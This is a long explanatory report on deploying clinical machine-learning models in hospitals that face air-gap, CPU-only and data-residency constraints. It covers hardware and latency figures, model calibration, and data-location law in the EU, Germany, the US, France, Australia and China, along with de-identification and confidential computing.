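# Running machine-learning models in hospitals and clinics under air-gap, CPU-only and data-residency constraints

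## What do air-gapped, CPU-only and data-residency constraints mean in a hospital?

Hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, to outline organs and tumours on scans, and to draft or search clinical text. A developer trains a model on past cases by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model on a new case. Training can happen almost anywhere, but inference has to fit into the hospital's daily work, run on machines the hospital can reach, and follow rules about where patient data may go. Many hospitals cannot send patient data to an outside AI service, have no graphics processors for clinical software, or cannot count on a network connection. These limits exclude many models that do well in published tests.

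Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland faced two of these constraints in the evaluation reported in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*. Regulations barred the researchers from sending patient data to outside services, and the hospital's own computers limited model size. The researchers tested open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They left out open-weight models of around 70 billion parameters because the hospital had no permitted place to run them at full precision. They also left out compressed versions of the larger models because compression would have confounded the comparison.

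### Three separate constraints

A data-residency rule limits where an organisation may store or process data, for example to a named country or to on-premises computers, which the hospital itself houses and controls. An air-gapped system, strictly defined, has no network path to anything outside it, but many systems called air-gapped are on the hospital's internal network and lack only a route to the internet. A CPU-only site runs models on the general-purpose processors (CPUs) found in every computer because it has no graphics processors (GPUs) for the work. A GPU runs large neural networks much faster, but it has its own separate memory, and affordable cards have little of it.

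*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital systems as "often CPU-based, air-gapped, and constrained by data-residency policies". It states this as background, without figures. *From Performance to Practice* (Lan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes hospitals behind strict firewalls running models on CPUs or on a single consumer-grade GPU.

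A hospital can have some of these constraints without the others. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan keeps its patient data inside a closed network, so its staff cannot process it with cloud services, but the hospital is not limited to CPUs. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a server there with eight high-end GPUs, which has run a language model of about a trillion parameters on the hospital network since September 14, 2026.

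The reverse case is a clinic with a cloud contract and ordinary PCs. Most clinical workstations have no separate GPU, according to *Stroke Lesion Segmentation in Clinical Workflows* (2025), but they don't need one when the model runs in an outside data centre. Other sites must keep their data in-house and are also short of GPUs. A data scientist interviewed for *We'll have to see how it works* worked in a "safe haven", a secure environment for health research (not a clinic), where about fifty projects had to share two GPUs and deep-learning work was "seriously stuck".

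Sometimes a clinic is allowed to send images out, and the only obstacle is a slow internet connection. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI screening for diabetic eye disease, includes one study in which slow internet delayed both the upload of images and the return of results.

### Where a model can run

The public cloud is at one end of the range. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, an alert in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient-record system, triggers a request for live patient data. Microsoft's Azure cloud then assembles the model's inputs and runs the model. The hospital needs a dependable connection and permission to send the data, but no special hardware.

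A cloud confined to one country offers the same service from data centres within that country. This can meet a residency rule about location, although privacy law has other requirements. A hospital still loses access to the service if its connection fails.

The next arrangement is on-premises computing with internet access, which does not guarantee that images stay in the hospital. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2024) found that most institutions still kept their image archives on-premises, while many AI vendors ran their models in the cloud. This leads to hybrid setups, in which vendor software inside the hospital connects to the vendor's cloud servers, or results come back through a proxy server across the firewall. According to *Infrastructure for innovation*, a report by the English health-policy charity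 The King's Fund, many of the National Health Service (NHS) providers that lead in AI development find the cloud expensive for large imaging datasets and are installing more servers of their own.

Some hospitals go further and cut the on-premises system off from the internet. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model service at University Hospital Bonn in Germany that staff reach over the hospital's internal network and that has no route to the public internet. The service is not air-gapped in the strict sense, since it is connected to the network of a hospital with more than 10,000 employees.

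A standalone device needs no network connection to run. *Aletheia* (2026) is a diagnostic aid for poorly resourced clinics, built on a 1.93 GB model file. The installer downloads and checks that file once. Afterwards, the program opens no outgoing connections, so it cannot leak patient data over the network. It also cannot receive corrections that way, and it has no mechanism for updating the model or going back to an earlier version.

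### The systems around the model

Wherever a model runs, it gets its inputs from the hospital's existing systems. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026), written by three executives of a hospital-software company, lists the main ones and the difficulty each presents. The EHR is full of unstructured text. The picture archiving and communication system (PACS) holds enormous image files. Laboratory results arrive as separate events, and bedside monitors produce a continuous stream of vital signs. Three standards carry most of this data: HL7 version 2 for messages between hospital systems, DICOM for images, and FHIR, a newer web-style interface to records. Because of local customisation, two hospitals using the same standard may still need different connections.

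A clinician orders a scan in the EHR or the radiology information system, and the scanner's images pass through a router into the archive. The examination then appears on a radiologist's reading list, and the finished report goes back to the clinician. An image model is most useful if its result is ready before the radiologist opens the case. At Guy's and St Thomas' in London, a commercial tool for estimating a child's bone age ran on dedicated hardware, and radiologists had to send each examination to it manually. About three months later, a study found no significant time saved. Gupta and colleagues think the manual forwarding most likely offset any time the tool saved.

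Connecting AI tools properly to hospital systems is slow, even with national funding. NHS England funded AI for chest scans in 66 hospital trusts and expected the first to start in December 2023. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues) reports that 24 trusts were live by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Contracts and local approvals caused much of the delay, but archives and radiology systems also differed between trusts, so engineers often had to repeat the integration in each one.

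A subtler problem for models that work from patient records is that their inputs can shift once they go into production. The team behind the Azure system above saw this happen even though it had carefully mapped its training data to the live feed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* puts the share of published clinical tools that reach real use at 10% or less, and gives the engineering needed to run them continuously as one reason.

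For security, hospitals also divide their networks into zones and allow only certain traffic between them. At Bonn, one zone accepts requests from the internal network, a second holds the chat interface and the model and has no outbound access, and an optional third permits a few named exceptions, such as checking a staff login. A model that needs the archive, the EHR and a viewing screen may need an approved connection across each zone boundary.

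Computers vary too much, even within one health service, for anyone to design for a standard "hospital hardware" specification. An NHS digital lead told The King's Fund of machines that struggle to run an email program and a web browser at the same time, while a neurosurgeon in the same report said their unit lacked nothing that the Mayo Clinic has. The charity also cites an estimate that 10–50% of NHS systems need modernising.

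### Three kinds of model, and what they need

Risk prediction takes a row of facts from the record (age, blood results, diagnoses) and returns a probability. In *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, a model at Amsterdam UMC runs every morning on the day's cardiology outpatients and estimates each one's chance of an unplanned admission or death within two years. Its output is so far used only for research. Running a model on many patients at set times like this is called batch scoring. The usual tool for this kind of tabular data is gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees added in sequence. Tabular foundation models are newer. They are large pretrained networks that use a set of labelled examples every time they predict, which makes them much heavier to run. Tanna and colleagues avoided this load through distillation, in which they trained small models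 (students) to reproduce the outputs of the large ones (teachers).

Image analysis applies a neural network to a picture or 3D scan, often to outline an organ or lesion, a task known as segmentation. Its computing needs vary widely. For ultrasound, which produces flat frames, the smaller of the two models in *Enabling Real-Time Point-of-Care Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) processed 51.7 frames per second on a single CPU core. A model that labels many structures throughout a 3D scan can need much more memory. In *Segment Everything, Materialize Nothing* (2026), a standard segmentation program ran out of memory on such a model, and the job fit only with a rewritten inference step.

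Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through a large share of the parameters, so the models need a lot of memory that can be read quickly. Quantization shrinks them by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which loses some fidelity. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Capacity over TFLOPS*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter on two ordinary computers, one with a processor from 2018 and one from 2022. The model fit in main memory on both but was far too large for their graphics cards, which had about 4 and 6 GB.

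Latency is the time from a request to the answer, and a latency budget is the longest delay the clinical task allows. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time. Handling more requests at once can raise throughput but slow the response to each user. The Hokkaido server generates 119 to 129 tokens a second for one user. With sixteen simultaneous requests, it generates 908 a second in total, about seven times as many, but each user gets only about 57.

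| Model | Memory | On a CPU | On GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees distilled from a tabular foundation model | under 1 MB | about 7 ms | not needed | Tanna and colleagues |
| Fastest tabular foundation model tested | tens to hundreds of MB | not reported | 187 ms | Tanna and colleagues |
| Brain MRI segmentation | 14 GB | 83 s | 2 s | Lan and colleagues |
| Many-structure 3D segmentation, rewritten inference | 9–10 GB | 6–14 min | 10–20 s | *Segment Everything, Materialize Nothing* |
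| Language model, 27 billion parameters | 20–25 GB | 0.6–2.4 tokens/s | does not fit a 4–6 GB card | Yune and colleagues |
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters | 595 GB for the parameters alone | not reported | 119–129 tokens/s on eight GPUs | Enda and colleagues |

These figures come from different machines and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. Boosted trees run well on a CPU. A scan analysis takes minutes instead of seconds, which is acceptable for some tasks. A large language model becomes too slow for conversation. At the measured rates, a 300-token answer takes about two and a half minutes on the faster of the two ordinary computers and over nine minutes on the slower one, compared with about 15 seconds at Bonn. Yune and colleagues suggest overnight batches instead.

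Some text tasks don't need a model that generates text. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compares ways of removing names and other identifiers from 300 hospital notes. A general language model took 3 hours 10 minutes on a GPU, while a compact model trained for the task took 5.3 minutes on a CPU. The rationale for *CardioLM* (2026), a set of small cardiology language models, is similar. European hospitals must often process data in-house, and compact models that label text run on standard hardware.

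### Ranking well and being right

Developers most often report a risk model's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher score than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome.

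A model can have the one without the other. Suppose that 1,000 patients fall into three groups, and that two models sort them identically.

| Group | Patients | With the condition | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Middle | 300 | 18 | 6% | 12% |
| Low | 600 | 6 | 1% | 2% |

Both models have an AUC of 0.83, counting ties as half. Model A's probabilities are exactly right, and Model B's are all doubled. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. That threshold makes sense if leaving a sick patient untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, because the two expected harms are then equal at a risk of 10%. The doctors treat 100 patients using Model A and 400 using Model B, but only 18 of the extra 300 have the condition. By the doctors' own weighting, catching 18 cases justifies at most 162 needless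 treatments, and they have given 282. A third model that divided every true risk by four would have the same AUC, but doctors using it would treat nobody.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Model B's ECE is 0.054. On their health datasets, Tanna and colleagues measured an ECE of about 0.06 for boosted trees distilled from larger models and 0.09 for boosted trees with default settings. Whether a gap of that size does harm depends on how many patients it moves across the threshold, which ECE does not measure.

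Developers often omit calibration. *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, a review of models for kidney disease, notes that most lack it. This can affect care on the ward. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* reports that Wong and colleagues found poor calibration and a high rate of false alarms when they tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on a large group of US hospital patients. Staff soon learn to ignore such a model's alerts, including the correct ones.

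## Where may patient data be processed, and which outside AI services does that leave?

Regulations stopped the Lausanne researchers from sending patient data to outside services. Many hospitals have the same policy even though no regulation requires it. The policy may come from a cautious reading of a statute, a contract with an insurer or public payer, or the hospital's own board. It helps to know which reason applies, because a board can reverse its own policy.

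European and American privacy law both let a hospital hire an outside company to process patient data on its behalf under a contract. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) overstate the restriction in *Bridging the gap* when they write that these laws forbid disclosing patient information to third parties, including companies that host language models. They later list the terms such a contract needs.

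### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does not require patient data to stay in the EU, but it does give health data extra protection. Article 9 bans processing health data except on listed grounds, including medical care. Article 28 requires a contract with any outside company that processes patient data for the hospital.

A hospital needs a further legal basis to send the data out of the EU. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the hospital can use contract clauses that the Commission has approved, but it must also check that the destination country's laws don't stop the recipient from following them. The remaining exceptions, such as a patient's explicit consent to a particular transfer, are too narrow for a service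 that handles every discharge letter.

The legal basis for transfers to the United States has been unstable. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement then in use because of US surveillance law. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision in July 2023, which covers only American companies that sign up to a set of privacy commitments. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A hospital that relies on it would be wise to have the approved clauses in its contract as well.

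The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) adds rules specific to health and creates the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing records across borders for care, research and policy. According to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025), the regulation's general provisions start to apply on March 26, 2027, and some duties follow in 2029 and 2031.

The regulation has no EU-wide rule on where data used for care must be located. Article 86 lets each country require healthcare providers to store the shared categories of record within the EU. The article covers storage and does not specify where a model may process a record.

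The rules for research are stricter. Article 87 requires the bodies that grant access to health data to store and process it in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. Researchers work inside a "secure processing environment", a closed computer system that logs who looked at what and keeps the logs for at least a year. They may download only non-personal data, so a company that gets several countries' records this way has to train its model inside that environment. A hospital running a finished model on its own patients' data has to check the GDPR and its national law instead.

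### Germany

Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's social code (§ 393 SGB V) restricts where patient data may be processed. It took effect on July 1, 2024, for the statutory health system, which covers around 90% of the population according to Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*. It applies to care providers, insurers and the companies that process data for them, but only when they use cloud computing, which the code defines as on-demand remote access to a scalable, shared pool of computing resources. A language-model service that an American company runs from Frankfurt fits this definition, but a hospital's own server ordinarily does not.

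A position paper from the association of German private hospitals (BDPK, 2026) reproduces the current conditions for processing health data in the cloud. The data may be processed in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a state that German social law treats as equivalent, or in a country with an adequacy decision. The company processing the data also needs an establishment in Germany and a current C5 attestation, which is an auditor's report against the German cybersecurity agency's security criteria. The hospital must implement the criteria that apply to customers.

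The section's scope is disputed. Under the strictest reading that BDPK reports, a cloud service does not comply if anyone in a country without an adequacy decision could access the data, even in theory. That would exclude a German data centre with night-time support staff in India, for example. The association argues that the GDPR already covers such access and leaves no room for stricter national rules.

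Part of the dispute is over whether the section itself permits cloud use. BVMed's *Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen*, from the medical-technology industry, holds that it does, on certain conditions. BDPK argues that the section provides no legal ground for processing health data and can at most specify security measures. On that view, some of the section's stricter demands would breach EU law. No court has settled the matter.

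The private hospitals asked parliament to also allow processing in countries without an adequacy decision, as long as the transfer meets the GDPR's general rules. They also asked it to accept an establishment anywhere in the EU. In the same month, the healthcare group Fresenius registered a lobbying project with similar aims, titled *Rechtssichere Cloud-Nutzung im Gesundheitswesen* (2026).

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), a government bill of August 14, proposes a narrower change. It would exempt maintenance and support access from the section only if encryption or another state-of-the-art measure ensures that the person connecting cannot read or otherwise process the data. The adequacy requirement and the need for a German establishment would remain. The Bundestag's *Umfassende Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen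 geplant* (2026) shows the bill before the lower house on October 1, and Pharma Deutschland's *Digitalgesetz schafft wichtige Grundlagen für eine bessere Gesundheitsversorgung* (2026) responded to a hearing on October 14. Until a new law takes effect, the 2024 text applies.

In addition to federal law, each of the sixteen German states has its own hospital law. BDPK gives the example of a cloud-based hospital information system that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern might allow if the hospital replaces patients' names with codes, while Hesse sets different or stricter conditions. German criminal law also protects medical secrecy, so the hospital must bind the cloud provider to confidentiality by contract.

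### The United States

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, does not restrict where patient data may be processed. HHS, the federal health department, confirms that a hospital may use a cloud provider with servers abroad if the provider signs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires from companies that handle patient data for a hospital. The hospital's risk analysis must also consider risks from the servers' location, such as attackers known to be active in that country.

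The regulator enforces the contract requirement. In July 2016, a health and science university in Oregon settled with it for $2.7 million. The violations included storing more than 3,000 people's data on a cloud server without such a contract, according to Caspio's *How to Choose HIPAA-Compliant Cloud Services for Healthcare*.

Some US rules outside HIPAA limit where patient data may be handled. JD Supra's *OCR Releases HIPAA Guidance on Cloud* warns that government bodies and third parties may put limits on offshore contractors. Since January 1, 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States. Florida has had a similar law since 2023, but it also allows records to be kept in Canada.

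A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts giving companies tied to China, Russia and four other countries access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data is encrypted or has no names. The rule matters for anyone considering a cheap model hosted by a Chinese company, but it doesn't stop a hospital from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and running it on its own server, because no patient data goes to the developer.

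### France, Australia and China

In France, a company that hosts health data for a hospital or a patient must hold a certificate, known as HDS, under Article L.1111-8 of the public health code. The current version of the standard requires certified hosts to store the data in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and to tell customers about any exposure to the laws of countries outside it. Holders of older certificates had until May 16, 2026, to comply. A hospital that hosts its own data needs no certificate.

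Section 77 of Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 bars the operators of the national My Health Record system, and their registered contractors, from holding or processing its records outside Australia. The system operator may still take out information that identifies nobody. The section does not cover the notes in a hospital's own system. For those, private hospitals follow the Privacy Act, which permits disclosure abroad but generally leaves the hospital responsible for what the recipient does. Public hospitals follow state law.

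China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classifies medical data as sensitive. An organisation that sends such data abroad generally needs the patient's separate consent and must use one of three official routes: a government security assessment, a certification or a standard contract. Under rules from 2024, the assessment becomes compulsory once the organisation has exported sensitive data on 10,000 people in a year. Detailed rules for the certification route took effect on January 1, 2026. Exemptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life or health. A separate health-ministry measure from 2014 forbids medical institutions from storing population health information on servers outside the country.

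The table applies these rules to a hospital that wants to send notes containing names to a language model in another country.

| Hospital | May it use a model hosted abroad? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU country with no extra national rule | Yes | Outside the EU, an adequacy decision or approved clauses |
| Germany, statutory system | In the EU, an equivalent state or a country with an adequacy decision | German establishment and C5 attestation; state law may add more |
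| France | Yes, if the stored data stays in the European Economic Area | Certified host |
| Most US states | Yes | Business associate agreement and risk analysis |
| Texas | Not for storing health records | Records stay in the United States |
| Australia, private hospital | Yes | Hospital generally answers for the recipient's conduct |
| China | Not if the provider stores the notes | An official route and separate consent |

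All of these regimes allow a model hosted in the hospital's own country if the provider meets the local conditions. A blanket ban on outside AI is therefore usually stricter than national law, though it may still be sensible.

### Why location does not settle who can get at the data

A server's location determines which country's police can seize it, but courts in other countries may still have authority over the company that runs it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, wherever they store it. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to produce emails it kept in Ireland.

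To get a foreign hospital's data under the act, American investigators still need legal process, normally a warrant from a judge for the contents of files, and a provider can contest it. A European cloud provider that belongs to an American group may then face conflicting duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not by itself a ground for handing over personal data, unless an international agreement supports it. China's privacy law similarly requires the Chinese authorities' approval before such a handover.

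Cloud companies point to their record. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. Amazon says it has not disclosed any business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since 2020, when it began reporting the number of such disclosures.

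These answers suggest that such orders are rare, and a warrant for one hospital's discharge letters does seem unlikely. But they also confirm that such orders are legally possible. Amazon has since opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own European companies and staff who live in the EU. That makes an order from outside the EU harder to carry out, but the parent company is still American.

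BDPK, which wants more cloud use, accepts that the risk needs managing. It writes that storing data mainly in the EU does not entirely rule out access during support or maintenance. A hospital worried about foreign orders to hand over data therefore has to ask who owns the provider and who holds the encryption keys, as well as where the data is stored.

### A contract with in-country processing

Under this arrangement, a hospital sends identifiable text over an encrypted connection to a provider that has agreed to process it in a named country or region. According to Workum and colleagues, the two most important terms for a language model are that the provider must not retain the data and must not train its models on it. Publicly available chatbots typically meet neither term, since they log conversations to improve the model.

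A contract protects against ordinary misuse by the provider and lets the hospital sue if the provider breaks it. It doesn't make the data unreadable to the provider, so the protection depends on the terms and on whether the provider keeps them.

A cloud service may store data in one place and process it in another. Microsoft sells the same language model on its Azure cloud in regional, zone-wide and global versions. With the global version, Azure keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography but may process each prompt (the text sent to the model) in any data centre in the world that runs the model. The hospital would therefore have data residency only for its stored files. Azure may also keep prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless Microsoft approves an exemption.

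Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 the US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to preserve new logs ended in September. The order did not cover business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A hospital is therefore much safer with a provider that stores nothing than with one that deletes data after a month.

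HIPAA does not require a cloud provider to supply documentation or allow an audit, according to the law firm ZwillGen's account of the federal guidance. A hospital that wants either must get it written into the contract, and a small hospital has little bargaining power against a company of Microsoft's size. Germany's C5 attestation helps because all of a provider's customers can rely on one independent audit.

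### Removing identifiers before sending

A hospital can also remove names, dates, addresses and record numbers on its own computers, send only the remaining text to an outside service, and put the names back when the answer returns. A compact model like the one in the *MedDeID* comparison can remove these details on a CPU. Language models can do this too, and the Lausanne researchers tested theirs on the task.

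The legal effect of de-identification differs by country. In the United States, HIPAA no longer restricts patient text once a hospital has de-identified it by one of two methods. The hospital can remove eighteen listed kinds of identifier, as long as it does not know that the remaining text could identify the patient, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

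The GDPR is stricter. If the hospital keeps a key that links the text back to the patient, the text is still personal data for the hospital. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same text might not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. This helps a hospital that uses an outside model, but the hospital must be able to show that the provider has no realistic way to identify the patient.

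Automatic removal catches most identifiers in patient notes, but not all. In 2017 Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network that found 97.4% of the identifiers in a standard public set of American hospital notes. In 2020 Beau Norgeot and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published Philter, a filter designed to delete too much rather than too little. It caught 99.5% of the identifying material in their own hospital's notes and 99.9% in the public set.

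To see what those percentages mean, suppose that a hospital sends 1,000 notes with ten identifiers each, and that every miss is independent of the others.

| Identifiers found | Identifiers left in | Notes with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | about 260 | about 230 |
| 99.5% | about 50 | about 50 |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 10 |

In practice misses cluster, because a filter that fails on an unusual surname fails on it every time. Fewer notes would leak than if misses were spread evenly, but some of them would name the patient throughout. The rates above also come from American notes in English. A hospital has to measure its own rates, particularly if it works in another language, because local abbreviations and form layouts can make a filter trained elsewhere fail.

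Even if a filter removes every item on the list, a rare disease, an unusual accident and the name of a small town can still identify someone. Deleting more details reduces that risk but can make the model's answer worse. For example, a model asked whether a patient's kidneys are getting worse needs the order of the blood tests and the time between them. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same number of days preserves both, so it is better than deleting the dates.

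Medical images can contain information that identifies the patient. DICOM files hold the patient's name in a header, which software can easily clear, and some scans have text printed into the picture. Head scans also include the face. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic rebuilt faces from the MRI scans of 84 volunteers and compared them with the volunteers' photographs using ordinary face-recognition software, which picked the right person as the best match for 70 of them. Software can remove the face from a scan, but this is of little use when the doctor needs to examine the face or the eye.

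Removing identifiers works well for short questions that need no patient history. On its own, it is weak protection for whole records, so hospitals that send those should also have a proper contract.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator at the cloud company could in principle read it then. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, so neither the administrator nor the cloud's operating software can read what it holds.

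Before sending any patient data, the hospital's computer requests an attestation from the remote machine. This is a statement, signed by the machine's chip, that identifies the chip and the exact software it has loaded. If the signature and software match what the hospital expects, the hospital's computer sends the data encrypted so that only the protected area of the remote machine can decrypt it. The model runs in that area, and its answer is encrypted before it leaves.

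The method originally worked only on CPUs, which ruled out large language models. Recent data-centre GPUs support it with little loss of speed. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models almost not at all.

Its guarantee depends on the chip. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a home-made device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that current Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and used them to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection as well. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack needs physical access to the server, and the chip makers don't count such attacks among those their products defend against.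 A hospital is therefore well protected against a curious administrator or a remote intruder, but less so against someone who controls the building where the server is kept.

The chip will not stop a model server inside the protected area from writing prompts to an outside log, so the hospital, or someone it trusts, has to inspect the software that the attestation identifies. The choice of models is also smaller than with an ordinary contract, because the model's owner has to offer the model in this form.

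Cloud providers remain subject to the law even when the patient data they hold is encrypted. Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* quotes the US regulator's view that a cloud company is still a business associate if it holds only encrypted data and has no key, so a hospital needs the usual business associate agreement with it. The pending German bill would give encryption more legal weight, but only for maintenance and support access. Running a model on health data in the cloud would still count as processing, and the rules on location and attestation would still apply.

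Confidential computing does make a difference when a foreign order requires a provider to disclose patient notes, because a provider that cannot decrypt the notes can hand over only encrypted data.

### The argument between cloud and on-premises

BDPK argues that cloud computing is safer and more capable. A big provider has guards, spare data centres and staff who watch for attacks around the clock, and a fire or power cut at one site does not cause the loss of patient records. A clinic group can move a patient from Hesse to Bavaria and see the whole history immediately. The association also says that European providers do not currently offer language models of the necessary quality, that the important ones come almost entirely from American companies, and that nobody can in practice separate those models from their makers' clouds.

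Those are the views of a trade association that wants a law changed, and the paper doesn't quantify them. The strongest argument concerns access to the best models. Workum and colleagues made the same argument in early 2025, although they would prefer hospitals to host models locally or on their own cloud servers. They wrote that the best general models were proprietary, so hospitals could not install them, and that local hosting was often too expensive. The claim that new AI software can run only in a cloud is too strong. Hokkaido University Hospital runs a trillion-parameter model on its own network, though on eight GPUs that few hospitals could afford. NHS providers also told The King's Fund that they were buying servers because of cloud prices, which casts doubt on the promised savings, at least for imaging.

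The case for on-premises processing is mainly about control. In *Sovereign Language Models for Regional Health Research*, Muslim, Mohd Asri and Lyons (2026) call a system sovereign, whoever made it, if the institution controls inference, patient-level data stays in the organisation, and joint research sends the analysis to each hospital instead of pooling the records. They focus on regional health services, which they say hold most of Europe's long-term clinical data but appear in few published studies of language models.

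Apart from privacy, Muslim and colleagues argue that a hospital that depends on an outside model can lose it through a commercial or political decision made elsewhere. A data-protection contract can't fully remove that risk. A downloaded open-weight model keeps working whatever its developer decides, though the hospital has to maintain it. They acknowledge that local control addresses only some of the usual objections to language models; a model on the hospital's own server can still produce a wrong summary.

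On-premises language models stop data from escaping through the hospital's own transfers to a provider, but not through its staff. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, overlook this second route when they present such models as a way to ensure data security.

Doctors can use a public chatbot on their phones, whatever the hospital has installed. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, one in five said they used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice, mostly to write up appointments or suggest diagnoses. The survey did not establish how many had pasted in identifiable details or whether their practices had approved the tools.

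In a survey of US healthcare staff that the publisher Wolters Kluwer released in January 2026, around 40% of respondents had come across unapproved tools at work, and nearly one in five had used one. The most common reason was speed, and others were better functions or the lack of an approved tool. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools to hospitals, so it has an interest in the finding. Neither survey followed staff before and after a hospital introduced a weak local model, so neither can show that poor tools drive people to public ones, though the reasons people gave suggest that they do.

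If they are right, a hospital that forbids every outside service and offers a slow or clumsy local model can end up with the worst outcome, in which staff put patient details into personal accounts that no contract covers. An in-country contract with zero retention would protect those patients better, as would a local model good enough that staff prefer it.

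## How quickly must a clinical model answer, and when is batch scoring enough?

A hospital that keeps its models in-house usually runs them on slower machines than a cloud company would, which can make a model too slow for some tasks. If a polyp detector runs a second behind the endoscope's camera, it marks tissue that the doctor has already passed. For most risk scores the slower machine makes almost no difference, because the patient's data take far longer to reach the model than the model takes to run.

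### Where the time goes

When a ward patient's blood pressure starts to fall, a nurse has to measure it and enter it in the EHR. Software then extracts the new value, combines it with the patient's other data, and runs the model. The EHR displays the score, and somebody has to notice it and act.

The first delay is the wait for the next measurement. At the hospital in *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management*, the sickest ward patients are due a full set of vital signs every 30 minutes and the most stable ones every 12 hours. Gaps can be long even for very ill patients. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* followed people with COVID-19. When they had no continuous monitoring, the longest quarter of the gaps between nurse observations lasted from about 4.6 to 15 hours.

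A measurement can take most of an hour to reach the patient's record. Han, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, measured this delay at South Korea's National Cancer Center. It averaged 44.7 minutes when nurses typed in the values and 4.3 minutes when monitors sent blood pressure, pulse and temperature straight to the record. The time until the rapid response team (specialists who see deteriorating ward patients) examined the patient also fell, from 41.8 to 27.5 minutes, though only 37 patients needed the team. The study compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have helped the team arrive sooner, but the monitors probably explain the faster charting.

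Jiao and Kannampallil (2024), in *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, fed live anaesthesia records from four hospitals in the St. Louis area to a neural network on a research server. Every minute, the network predicted how long each operation would last. Data took 2.7 to 3.3 minutes on average to get from the clinician's keyboard into a prediction. Despite this delay, the network's average error over ten months was 27 minutes, compared with 52 for the surgical schedule.

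The model itself runs in milliseconds if it uses boosted trees. The distilled trees of Tanna and colleagues take about 7 ms on a CPU, and *Dual-layer edge intelligence for secure real-time medical IoT* reports about 4 ms for a similar model of bedside data. The second model's accuracy figures mean little because they come from 194 records, but the timing is believable.

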